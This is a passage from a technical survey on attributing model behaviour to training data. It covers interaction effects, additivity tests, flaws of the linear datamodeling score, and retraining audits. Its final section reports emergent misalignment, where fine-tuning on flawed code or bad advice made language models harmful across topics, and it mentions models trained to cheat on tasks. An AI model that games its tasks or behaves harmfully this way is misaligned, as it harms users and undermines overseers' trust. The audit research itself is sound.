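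These interactions can be large. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, for which earlier research had identified three main attention heads and eight backups. The intact model favors the correct name over the wrong one by a margin of 2.57. Ablating the three main heads lowers the margin by only 0.28, because the backups compensate. Ablating the main heads and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. An auditor who ablated only the main heads would badly underestimate the mechanism's importance.

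### Comparing two removals with their combination

The most direct test of additivity compares four conditions, or arms. For two units or groups A and B, the auditor calculates

f(all) − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without both)

This is the interaction from the first section, measured with all the other units in place.

Variation between training runs limits how small an interaction this test can detect. Suppose the harmful-answer rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between seeds, and the auditor trains 12 models per arm, as Paulo and colleagues did for each of their conditions. The average for each arm then has a standard error of 4/√12, or about 1.2 points. The interaction estimate combines four independent averages, so its standard error is twice as large, about 2.3 points. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting an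 interaction of about 2.8 standard errors, or 6.5 points. An estimate near zero from these 48 models is therefore compatible with an interaction of several points. Detecting a 2-point interaction equally reliably would take about 126 models per arm, or 504 in total.

The test takes much less compute for components because it requires no retraining, so there is also no training noise. Sampling can still add noise if the outcome is a rate of harmful answers, and a result from a few prompts may not hold for others.

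Even without noise, the contrast can miss an interaction that involves a third unit. With three copies of a document, removing any two changes nothing, so all four outcomes are 1 and the contrast is zero. Splitting all the copies between A and B would reveal the redundancy, and varying which other units are present would also help. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) does the latter for a model's input features by adding them in random order. It scores each pair from −1, when each feature contributes mainly after the other has been added, to +1, when whichever is added first makes the other unnecessary. But for training data, every step in such an order would require another training run.

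### Removing larger and larger groups

An auditor who suspects a cluster of related units can remove 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then compare each measured effect with the sum of the removed units' scores. If the measured effects increasingly exceed the sums, the remaining units were probably making up for the missing ones. If they fall further below the sums, the removed units probably depended on one another.

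The auditor should add units to the group in random order. Removing the highest-scoring units first would make the curve flatten even if effects added up perfectly, because each new unit has a smaller effect than the last. The curve can also flatten because the behavior has disappeared and can't decrease further. The auditor also has to remove enough units. In the example with 11 documents, nothing happens until the sixth is removed, so a test that stopped at four would suggest that none of the documents mattered.

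*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) applied this kind of test to a model trained on data from biological cells, ablating internal features one, two and three at a time. The joint effect was 0.74 of the sum of the individual effects for pairs and about 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway. The deviation from additivity grew with the size of the group, although the evidence for triples comes from only eight of them. Of 5,000 effects on other features, 94.1 percent were smaller than the sum and 0.14 percent were larger.

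The paper calls this pattern redundancy. Its measurements don't support its conclusion that the model has no features that require several others to be present at once. If a feature needs two others, ablating either one removes it, so ablating both does less damage than the sum predicts, as the experiment found. A backup produces the opposite pattern, as in GPT-2 small, where the joint damage was greater than the sum. An auditor should therefore check whether the joint damage is greater or less than the sum and not rely on the word "redundancy," which researchers use for both patterns.

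### Estimating the residual from overlapping subsets

Another test measures how much of an outcome's variation comes from interactions in general, without identifying the units involved. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* shows how to do this by training models on pairs of overlapping subsets. The first subset includes each unit with probability p. To make the second, the investigator leaves each unit as it was (present or absent) with probability ρ, and otherwise draws it again at the same rate p. The next step is to multiply the two outcomes and average over many pairs:

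h(ρ) = average of f(first subset) × f(second subset) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

Here B₀ is the square of the average outcome, B₁ is the variance that single units explain, B₂ is the variance from interactions between pairs, and so on. An interaction among k units contributes in proportion to ρᵏ, so the larger interactions fade quickly as ρ gets smaller. The investigator measures h at a few small values of ρ and fits a curve to estimate B₀ and B₁. At ρ = 1 the two subsets are identical, and h(1) is the sum of all the terms. What remains is the residual of the best additive model:

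residual = h(1) − B₀ − B₁

This test needs no scores, and the number of subsets it requires grows as 1/ε³ for an error of ε, regardless of the number of units. For an ordinary regression on n units, the number grows as n/ε² in the worst case. With many units and a moderate ε, the test needs far fewer subsets than regression, but it still takes a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 600 pairs of subsets for each of three values of ρ, with ten training runs per subset, or 12,000 small networks per value. At about 30 seconds a network, all three values would take roughly 300 hours on one graphics processor. The repeated runs are important because any training noise left in h(1) would look like interaction.

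The experiment used the same networks for all 1,000 test images. As mentioned earlier, the residual was below 10 percent of the average squared outcome for almost half of the images. Dividing the residual by h(1) − B₀ instead would give the share of the variance that comes from interactions. The estimates were somewhat unstable. Using smaller values of ρ changed the ranking of the images, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.8.

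The result also depends on the inclusion rate. In the example with 11 documents, interactions account for 99 percent of the variance at a rate of 0.9. But the behavior disappears in only about one subset in 3,400, so an auditor testing 1,200 subsets would probably see it in all of them and have no variation to analyze. At a rate of 0.5, the behavior appears in half of the subsets, and interactions account for a third of the variance. An auditor who expects a threshold should therefore test at both a low rate and a high one.

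### Adding interactions to influence functions

If effects don't add up, an auditor can use a surrogate that includes interactions. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a second-order term to the usual influence estimate. Write uᵢ = H⁻¹∇Lᵢ for the direction in which removing example i moves the parameters. The predicted change in the outcome m from removing a group S is then

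−Σ wᵢ + (1/2n²) Σ Σ uᵢᵀ M uⱼ (sums over the examples i and j in S)

where M is the matrix of second derivatives of m with respect to the parameters. The first part is the ordinary sum. The second has a term for every pair, which depends on whether the two examples move the model in similar directions. If the outcome is a loss that curves upward, removing two similar helpful examples raises it by more than the sum predicts. For classifiers, the paper shows that similar examples tend to be redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different labels, since together they show where the boundary lies.

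The researchers tested this by retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. They removed groups of similar examples, where sums work worst. In all six, the new estimate ranked the removals' effects better than the ordinary sum did, raising the rank correlation by as much as 0.67. Removing similar examples is a more relevant test for an auditor than removing random ones, but the models were small, and a better ranking does not guarantee the right effect sizes.

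The correction is also incomplete, because it accounts for curvature in the outcome but still assumes that the parameters move in proportion to the number of examples removed. In the earlier example of 25 ones among 100 numbers, the outcome was the parameter itself, so M is zero and the prediction stays at 0.1875, while the true change is 0.25. In 2020, Basu and others proposed a correction for the movement of the parameters, but it was unstable in these retraining tests.

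The interaction term also helped with choosing data. The researchers selected 5 percent of about 270,000 training examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over seven tasks, the model scored 66.9 with their method, 63.0 with randomly chosen examples and 57.3 with examples chosen by ordinary influence scores, which ignore interactions. However, this experiment measured useful abilities, and it added data instead of removing it.

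### Tensor-network datamodels

Another approach is to fit a more flexible surrogate to measured outcomes. The obvious choice is to add a term for every pair of units, then every triple and so on, but the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable. Heidari and colleagues instead use tensor networks, which build large interactions out of small factors. One version predicts the outcome as a sum of R products:

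g(z) = Σ ∏ (αᵣᵢ + βᵣᵢzᵢ) (sum over r = 1 to R, product over all units i)

A single product can represent a fact that requires ten documents, because z₁z₂…z₁₀ is already in this form. Redundancy is also compact. If a model needs two facts and each has three interchangeable sources, the outcome is

f(z) = [1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)] × [1 − (1 − z₄)(1 − z₅)(1 − z₆)]

This expression has 49 terms when multiplied out, including one that involves all six sources, but the tensor network needs only four products. Another version, the tensor train, links the factors in a chain and works best when interchangeable sources are next to each other.

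To test these surrogates, Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic problems that combined several relations, such as "add 4" and "add 7." They divided the training data into 24 groups, some of which taught the same relation. After seeing the outcomes for 1,024 of the nearly 17 million possible subsets, each surrogate predicted the outcomes for new subsets. It also predicted what would happen if the researchers removed every source of one necessary relation. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

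| Surrogate | Squared error on new subsets (normalized) | Error on removing every source of a relation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With all pairs | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| With all pairs and triples | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| With a few selected pairs and triples | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The tensor train's squared error on new subsets was 89 percent lower than the linear model's, but its error on the complete removal, which is closer to what an auditor would do, was only about 50 percent lower. The first column alone is not enough to judge a surrogate, because the one with a few selected interactions predicted new subsets much better than the linear model but had more than twice the linear model's error on the complete removal.

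The researchers designed this task to have structure that tensor networks represent well. The advantage was smaller on more ordinary tasks. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on associations between facts about sports and music, a tensor network raised R² on new subsets from 0.579 to 0.668. On a news-classification task, the tensor train estimated Shapley and Banzhaf values slightly better than the other surrogates at 128 observed subsets, but simpler surrogates did better across the full range of sample sizes. Tensor networks still require hundreds of training runs, so an auditor with thousands of documents would first have to combine them into a few dozen groups.

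### Finding backup components

When testing components, an auditor can save computation by looking only for interactions with a known mechanism. Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate component in the intact network and again after ablating the known mechanism, then rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. This takes two evaluations per candidate. They prove that the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the known mechanism, of every size. They also prove that measuring single components in the intact network can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component, since neither has an effect while the main mechanism works.

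In GPT-2 small, the method identified the eight backup heads with an AUC of 0.941. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Among methods that used only the intact network, ablating heads one at a time reached 0.603 and the best alternative reached 0.665. To check whether any equally damaging ablation would reveal the backups, the researchers ablated 16 other sets of three heads that disturbed the network about as much. With those sets, the AUC fell to about 0.40. An auditor therefore has to know the main mechanism to find its backups. The method also does not show that it has found every backup. When Gong and colleagues added the heads it selected to their account of the mechanism, a measure of incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

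### The case against assuming additivity, and the case for it

Gunn argues that researchers should stop relying on additivity to predict the effects of deleting data, because the error becomes unacceptable once the deletion is large enough. Gunn's second objection is that more computation can't reduce this error, since even perfect scores leave out the interactions. The third is the problem of closely related examples mentioned earlier.

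Gunn's alternative is a Taylor series in the decrease of each example's weight. The first-order terms give the usual additive prediction, the second-order terms cover pairs of examples, the third-order terms cover triples, and so on. There are too many terms to store, since a trillion training examples have a trillion squared second-order terms alone. The method therefore stores only the terms' projections onto random directions. It computes these projections by carrying short polynomials, instead of ordinary numbers, through the training calculation. Computation and storage grow roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the error, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as much of each.

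The guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, a condition Gunn calls stability. These terms did shrink quickly in the experiments with microgpt, which learns to generate names. Gunn then predicted how deleting all 18 names containing "x" would change the model's loss on the name "max." Second- and third-order predictions were more accurate than the additive one. This is a useful example of deleting related data, but it is a single deletion from a tiny model's training data, and Gunn did not measure how stability changes with model or dataset size.

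Thresholds could be a problem for this method too. In the gradual version of the earlier example, where 11 documents each add 2 to the log-odds, the Taylor series for the probability converges only if the auditor removes five documents or fewer. With six or more removed, which is when the behavior starts to disappear, adding more terms eventually makes the prediction worse. Measuring log-odds instead would avoid this problem in the example, because they are exactly linear.

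The main defense of additivity is that it often works for random removals, as Gunn accepts. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* offers an explanation. Two large random subsets share many examples, and the rest of each is a random sample from the same data, so models trained on them should behave similarly. The paper proves that the residual must be small if outcomes stay similar even when the subsets overlap little more than they would by chance. Random removal also rarely eliminates a whole cluster.

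This defense does not cover an auditor who deliberately removes a cluster. For a chosen group of k units, the paper's worst-case limit on the error is (1 − p)^(−k/2) times the square root of the residual. At p = 0.5, the multiplier for 20 documents is 1,024, so even a residual of 0.0001 allows an error of about 10, although a harmful-answer rate only ranges from 0 to 1. Ilyas and colleagues found nothing so extreme when they deleted chosen images from CIFAR-10. The measured effects grew roughly in proportion to the number deleted, or more slowly, but the outcome was a margin rather than a harmful-answer rate.

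## How fit statistics mislead

Papers on attribution usually report a single number for how well summed scores predict the results of retraining. An auditor can't conclude from a high number that removing the top-scoring documents will have the predicted effect, and a low number can be misleading too.

### The LDS and three other measures

The most common measure for training data is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*, the paper that also presented the attribution method of that name. Calculating it takes six steps:

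1. Choose a query, such as a test picture or a prompt with a fixed answer, and an outcome to measure on it.
2. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
3. Train at least one model on each subset and record the outcome, preferably averaged over several seeds.
4. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it.
5. Rank the subsets by measured outcome and again by summed score, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders match and close to 0 if the scores do no better than guessing.
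6. Repeat this for the other queries, using the same trained models, and average the results.

Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 models are enough. *LoRIF*, for example, used 100 subsets that each contained half of the data.

Three other measures are common. The mean squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted and measured outcomes. R² compares this error with the variance of the outcome across subsets:

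R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the outcome)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the scores do no better than always predicting the average. The leave-one-out correlation compares each example's score with the measured effect of removing that example alone. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that this effect is noisy in any one training run, so investigators should average it over many runs.

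R² and the mean squared error require predictions in the same units as the outcome. The LDS doesn't, so investigators can use it to compare methods whose scores have no meaningful units.

### A better fit can give a worse answer

Take the two duplicate documents from the first section and add 39 other documents, each of which raises the outcome by 0.5 regardless of what else is present:

f(z) = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ + 0.5(z₃ + z₄ + … + z₄₁)

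An investigator fits the best additive model to random subsets that keep each document with probability p, then tests it on more subsets of the same kind. With unlimited data, the results are:

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.991 | 0.976 |
| Correlation between predictions and outcomes | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0081 | 0.0625 |
| Predicted effect of removing both duplicates | 0.2 | 1 |
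| *True effect of removing both duplicates* | *1* | *1* |

The model fitted at 0.9 does best on all three statistics, but its prediction for the duplicates is a fifth of the correct value. Its rank correlation, which the LDS uses, is also about 0.99. Its leave-one-out correlation is exactly 1, because removing a duplicate has an effect of 0 and a score of 0.1, while removing any other document has an effect of 0.5 and a score of 0.5.

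The statistics look good because the 39 other documents account for 99 percent of the variance in the outcome, and the additive model predicts their effects correctly. The model is badly wrong only when both duplicates are missing, which happens in 1 percent of subsets. A test with 100 subsets has a 37 percent chance of including no such subset.

Testing at p = 0.5 helps with pairs but not with larger clusters. If ten documents can all replace one another, a random half of the data lacks all ten about once in 1,024 draws, so a test with 100 subsets has only a 9 percent chance of including one that lacks the whole cluster.

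*Concept-TRAK* (2025), which traces how image generators learn visual concepts, rejects the LDS partly for this reason. When a concept is common in the training data, random removal leaves many pictures that show it, and the effect of removal can rise sharply once enough of them are gone. The paper instead checks whether the highest-scoring pictures show the concept. This avoids the problem with random subsets but doesn't test what would happen without those pictures. It would also have been useless for Paulo and colleagues' examples, because they were all bad advice and even a random ranking would have passed.

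### Scores of the wrong size

Suppose a method's scores predict perfectly, and someone then divides every score by two. The sums keep their order, so the LDS does not change. But if removing 40 documents lowers the harmful-answer rate by 20 percentage points, the halved scores predict a drop of only 10 points. R², however, would fall from 1 to 0.75, even if the investigator adjusted the constant so that the average prediction was right.

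Published scores often rank removals well while underestimating their effects, as the influence estimates did in tests by Koh and colleagues. They proved that in some restricted cases, such as removing copies of one example, the true effect lies approximately between the predicted effect and a fixed multiple of it, which is larger when training uses weaker regularization. Such a bound helps explain the underestimates, but it doesn't determine how large a particular effect is.

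TRAK's scores have the wrong size partly because it compresses the gradients. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyze the effect of compressing gradients from d entries to k. If the query is identical to a training example, compression multiplies that example's score by roughly k/d. For an unrelated example, the factor is roughly √(k/d). In a network with 2 million parameters and gradients compressed to 20,000 entries, the first score would shrink about a hundredfold and the second about tenfold, so no single correction could fix both.

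Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK separates very influential examples from weak ones but does not preserve the exact ranking of examples. That is good enough for choosing documents to inspect, but not for claiming an effect size. Their main proofs assume that the model has fewer parameters than training examples, which isn't true of many neural networks.

An investigator can partly correct the scale of the scores by plotting measured outcomes against summed scores and fitting a line. A slope of 2 means the scores are half as large as they should be. But this correction calibrates the scores only for subsets like those in the plot. In the example with 41 documents, the slope at p = 0.9 is exactly 1, but the prediction for the duplicates is still wrong.

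### Averages that hide the harmful queries

The published LDS is an average over queries, most of which may be unrelated to the behavior under investigation. If 95 ordinary queries have an LDS of 0.9 and five harmful ones have an LDS of 0, the average is 0.855.

Rare behaviors can also drop out of the average. If a model never gives a harmful answer to some prompt, whatever subset it trains on, the outcome does not vary and the correlation is undefined. Heidari and colleagues record such cases as undefined, whereas *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* sets the correlation to zero. If half of an auditor's prompts have undefined correlations and the rest have an LDS of 0.8, the average is 0.8 if the auditor leaves out the undefined cases and 0.4 if they count as zero.

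Additive models may also fit worst where an auditor most needs them. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, the fit looked much worse for borderline pictures than for confidently classified ones. A prompt that a model answers harmfully about half the time is similarly borderline, and a modest change in the data could make the answers mostly harmful or mostly harmless.

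The paper's normalized residual may exaggerate the difference, though. It is

(variance from interactions) / (mean² + variance)

where the mean and variance are those of the outcome across random subsets. Consider two queries that vary by the same amount for the same reasons:

| | Confident query | Borderline query |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 3 | 0 |
| Variance of the margin | 1 | 1 |
| Variance from interactions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
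| Normalized residual | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| R² of the best additive model | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These numbers come from the paper's formula, not from measurements. In both cases, the additive model explains half of the variation between subsets, but the normalized residual makes it look excellent for the confident query and poor for the borderline one.

The same problem affects a second statistic in the paper. For about 44 percent of the test pictures, outcomes on pairs of overlapping subsets were so similar that their average product was more than 0.9 times the average squared outcome. The paper uses this similarity to explain why additive models fit well. But outcomes with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 would pass 0.9 even if all of the variance came from interactions, because the squared mean is 9 and the average squared outcome is 10. Subtracting the mean before computing either statistic would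 solve both problems.

### Training noise lowers the score

The statistics discussed so far make additive models look better than they are. Training noise makes them look worse, because no score can predict differences between runs on the same subset.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* calculates how much this matters. Let λ be the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance of the average outcome between subsets, and let R be the number of runs per subset. Then

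observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

To measure λ, the researchers trained 12,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (300 subsets with 40 runs each). They also fine-tuned 8,000 copies each of two language models, BERT on QNLI (a question-answering task) and GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text. The table shows the average LDS one would calculate for scores with a true correlation of 0.50 and for perfect scores.

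| | λ | True 0.50, one run per subset | True 0.50, five runs | Perfect scores, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

An LDS of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 with one run per subset would be close to the highest achievable score, but the same score on QNLI would be mediocre. Noise between runs is probably much larger on CIFAR-10 because those networks started from random weights, while each language model started from the same pretrained weights in every run.

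The amount of data removed also matters. If effects add up, the variance between subsets is proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the share of the data in each subset. Keeping 99 percent of the data instead of 50 percent divides this variance by about 25. If the noise stayed the same, λ on CIFAR-10 would rise from 3.43 to about 87, and with one run per subset, even perfect scores would correlate only about 0.11 with the measured outcomes. Auditors usually want to remove small sets, so they need many runs to tell poor scores from noisy measurements.

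### Correcting the LDS for noise and small samples

The usual remedy for training noise is to train more models on each subset and average them. With a fixed budget, though, more runs per subset means fewer subsets. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* instead estimates the noise and subtracts it:

1. Train at least two models on each subset.
2. Calculate the variance between runs on the same subset, and average it over all subsets. This estimates the noise variance.
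3. Divide the noise variance by the number of runs per subset, and subtract the result from the observed variance of the subset averages.
4. Use the reduced variance when calculating the correlation.

Suppose that on CIFAR-10 the true variance between subsets is 1 and the noise variance is 3.43. With two runs per subset, the averages have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2, or about 2.7, so a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.30. Subtracting the noise term, 3.43/2, leaves a variance of 1 and brings the correlation back to 0.50.

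With plain averaging, the error is guaranteed only to fall with the cube root of the total number of runs, even with the best balance between the number of subsets and the runs per subset. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a thousand times as many runs. The correction reduces this to a hundred times as many, because the error then falls with the square root. In the experiments, the correction with two runs per subset could reproduce the standard five-run LDS just as accurately with 2 to 5 times fewer training runs in total. On CIFAR-10, it also removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 runs per subset. The derivation applies to the ordinary correlation, and converting the result to a rank correlation assumes that predictions and outcomes jointly follow a normal distribution, which was a good approximation in the experiments.

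The scores themselves can also be noisy, because they depend on which trained model the investigator analyzed and on any random compression. Averaging the scores from several models helps but takes more computation. The paper shows how to forecast the benefit from a few sets of scores:

correlation with E sets = correlation with K sets × √((1 + c/K) / (1 + c/E))

where c is the ratio of noise to signal in the scores. If c is 1 and two sets give a correlation of 0.40, ten sets should give about 0.47. Forecasts from only two sets were within 0.008 of the measured values in most of the tests. TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five sets, because scores from a single model varied so much.

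The third correction concerns the number of subsets. With few subsets, the rank correlation is too low on average. A true value of 0.40 would average about 0.32 with four subsets and 0.39 with 32. An old formula removes this bias by combining the rank correlation ρ with Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of subsets the scores put in the right order:

corrected value = ((M + 1)ρ − 3τ) / (M − 2)

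where M is the number of subsets. On CIFAR-10, the corrected LDS was as accurate with 32 subsets as the ordinary one with 96, and its error was only 3.2 percent with four.

That last figure is less useful to an auditor than it looks, because it describes an average over 2,000 test pictures, and averaging cancels most of the random error in the individual correlations. For a single query and 32 subsets, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.18, so an auditor with a handful of harmful prompts would still need many more subsets. These corrections also don't help with the duplicates, because they only make the estimate of how well the scores rank *random* subsets more accurate.

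### Good surrogates with a low LDS

The LDS evaluates sums of scores, so it can't measure how well a surrogate with interaction terms predicts. To calculate an LDS for such a surrogate, an investigator must first reduce it to one score per unit, such as the unit's Shapley value, which discards the interactions.

Heidari and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function from the first section, in which a model needs two facts and each fact has two sources. Each document has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the scores of any two documents add up to 1/2. Four of the six possible pairs supply both facts and have a true outcome of 1, while the other two supply the same fact twice and have a true outcome of 0. Because the summed scores are all equal, the LDS for subsets of two documents is undefined, even though the Shapley values are exact and the surrogate they came from predicts every outcome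 perfectly.

Similar losses occurred in their retraining experiments. In a version of their arithmetic task with eight groups of training data, they compared each surrogate's own predictions with the sums of its Shapley values:

| Surrogate | Rank correlation of direct predictions | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Kernel (predicts from similar subsets) | 0.738 | 0.386 |
| Tensor train | 0.697 | 0.358 |

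The kernel and tensor-train surrogates have barely better LDS values than the linear one, but their own predictions correlate about twice as well with the outcomes. With 12 groups, replacing the tensor train's predictions with summed scores lowered its correlation from an already low 0.164 to 0.031. The gap may be smaller on tasks with weaker interactions, but someone choosing a surrogate by its LDS could reject the ones that handle interactions best.

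The rank correlation of direct predictions avoids this problem but still does not measure the size of the errors, so Heidari and colleagues also report the two error measures compared in the previous section.

### Settings that change the result

An attribution method's LDS depends strongly on its settings. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied these settings for several derivative-based methods on two image datasets and one text dataset, using 50 retrained models for each LDS calculation. For one version of influence functions, raising the damping term from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. A change that large could easily reverse the order of two methods, so comparing a carefully tuned new method with older ones at default settings gives little evidence about which is better.

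The best settings also varied between tasks. Calculating scores from a model saved after five passes through the data worked best for a small network trained on handwritten digits but poorly for a larger network trained on photographs. Settings also affect one another. Park and colleagues could not explain why TRAK's LDS sometimes fell when they compressed the gradients less, which should preserve more information. Wang and colleagues trace this to the damping term, which TRAK sets to zero by default. With enough damping, compressing the gradients less did improve the LDS.

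Comparing damping values normally requires retraining models, which attribution methods are supposed to make unnecessary. Wang and colleagues propose choosing the damping using a single trained model. For each candidate value, they calculate an indicator between 0 and 1 from the model's gradients, average it over some test examples, and pick the value whose average is closest to 0.5. Across six combinations of dataset, model and compression, this usually gave a much higher LDS than using no damping, and often came close to the best available.

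Choosing the damping by LDS is convenient, but it can make effect-size estimates worse. More damping generally makes the scores smaller, and the LDS does not measure their size. The chosen setting also suits random subsets, so a different one may work better for removing a cluster of related documents.

### What to report instead

A more useful statistic is the error on the removals that the audit is about, in the units of the outcome. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether 40 documents cause a model's harmful answers. The report could read:

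- Removing the 40 documents lowered the harmful-answer rate from 45 to 31 percent, a drop of 14 percentage points (95 percent interval: 11 to 17).
- The scores had predicted a drop of 6 points, so they were off by 8.
- Removing 40 random documents lowered the rate by 1 point (95 percent interval: −2 to 4).

These figures are invented, but the intervals are realistic for 12 training runs per condition and a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. The figures show that the documents matter and that the scores seriously underestimate their effect, neither of which an LDS of 0.9 would have shown.

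The uncertainty intervals have to reflect the number of training runs and, for averages over random subsets, the number of subsets. Asking the same 12 models 2,000 questions does not give 2,000 independent measurements, because an unusual training run can affect all of a model's answers. The auditor should also report results for the harmful prompts separately.

The random baseline is necessary because removing any data changes the training run, and some behaviors may weaken no matter which documents are removed. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* describes an established version of this test, which compares removing the highest-scoring examples with removing random ones. Several random sets are better than one because a single set could happen to include important documents.

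When the removed groups differ in size, a second useful baseline predicts the effect of removal from the number of documents removed alone. Attribution scores are worth computing only if they predict better than this baseline. In one of Koh and colleagues' case studies, the groups were sets of examples labeled by different automatic rules. A group's influence depended on how many examples the rule had labeled, not on how accurate the labels were, so counting examples would have ranked the groups fairly well. In another case study, the groups were examples written by different crowdworkers, and a group's size did not predict its influence.

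Retraining a model to test even one removal may take too much computation. *LoRIF* suggests the tail-patch score as a substitute. The investigator takes the highest-scoring examples for a query, trains the finished model on them for one more step, and measures how much the probability of the answer rises. The score closely tracked the LDS for most methods the paper compared. But it measures the effect of showing a model some examples again, which can be very different from the effect of never having shown them. If a model has already learned dangerous instructions from two duplicate documents, another step on either one will barely change its answers, so the tail-patch score will be close to zero for the documents that taught it.

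## What retraining tests show about harmful behavior in language models

Several research teams have scored fine-tuning data for an unwanted behavior, removed the highest-scoring examples, and retrained the model to see what changed. Most studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a language model harmful across many topics.

### Emergent misalignment

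In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice and with training in which models learned to cheat on their tasks. The effect occurs in several model families. Extra training alone does not explain it, because harmless versions of the same datasets have no comparable effect. Models did not become broadly misaligned when their training prompts said that the flawed code was for educational purposes, so the stated purpose of the examples also matters.

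One possible explanation is that a model already represents harmful characters, or personas, from its earlier training. Imitating such a persona helps the model predict bad advice, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens the persona, which then affects other answers. If this is right, an auditor should expect a lot of redundancy, because thousands of different examples could strengthen the same persona.

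### Removing bad advice and retraining

Paulo and colleagues used three training sets of bad advice, about cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 examples. Their main model was OLMo 3 7B, an open model that gives acceptable answers to more than 95 percent of the test questions before fine-tuning. The 44 questions range from "If you were ruler of the world, what would you do?" to emergencies such as a child who may have swallowed a battery.

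The researchers scored the training examples using the misaligned model's own answers, ten per question. They weighted each answer's gradient by the answer's grade minus the average grade for that question, and combined the weighted gradients. Harmful and harmless answers therefore get weights of opposite sign, and features that all the answers share, such as being in English, largely cancel out. They then compared the combined gradient with each training example's gradient, using EK-FAC and gradient similarity.

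They also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. The table puts the two career-advice removals from the first section beside the others, with rates averaged over 12 models per condition:

| Examples removed | Harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
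| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

EK-FAC did slightly better than gradient similarity, and both did much better than ranking examples by length or training loss. Repeating some of the remaining examples, so that every model trained for the same number of steps, made almost no difference. Scores calculated from only half of the test questions worked about as well, so the scores were not just fitted to those particular questions.

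The researchers ranked the examples by score, divided them into ten equal groups, and trained on one group at a time. The most influential group produced a rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth of the examples, and the least influential group produced a rate about 20 points below it. Between these extremes, the rate mostly followed the ranking, though not at every step.

It is less clear why some examples matter more. Many of the most influential ones are wrong, such as advice to a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random, while many of the least influential are only weak, such as advice to prepare for a sales job by reading about negotiation and practicing on friends. But when a language model graded the examples for wrongness, overconfidence and similar properties, the grades correlated only moderately with influence, and selecting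 data by grade changed the harmful-answer rate less than selecting by influence did. Some examples may matter more partly because they teach bad career advice itself more strongly. Models trained only on the least influential 20 percent gave bad career advice slightly less than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for models trained on the full dataset.

### Why these effects cannot add up

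Without the bad advice, the harmful-answer rate is close to zero. If effects added up, the 5,900 examples would together account for about 45 percentage points, and removing a random fifth of them would lower the rate by about 9. In fact, doing so barely changed the rate. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, as in the earlier calculations, the difference between two 12-model averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a 9-point drop would have been obvious.

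The targeted removals lead to a second contradiction. In an additive model, the most influential fifth of the examples would contribute 5 points and the least influential fifth −10, so the other three fifths would have to contribute the remaining 50. That is almost 17 points per fifth, more than three times the contribution of the supposedly most influential examples. But in the experiment on separate tenths, the examples in the middle produced less harm than those at the top.

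Neither argument uses the influence scores, so a better scoring method would not help. Converting the rates to log-odds would not help either. With a starting rate of 5 percent, adding effects on that scale predicts that removing a random fifth would lower the rate from 45 to 32 percent, an even larger error.

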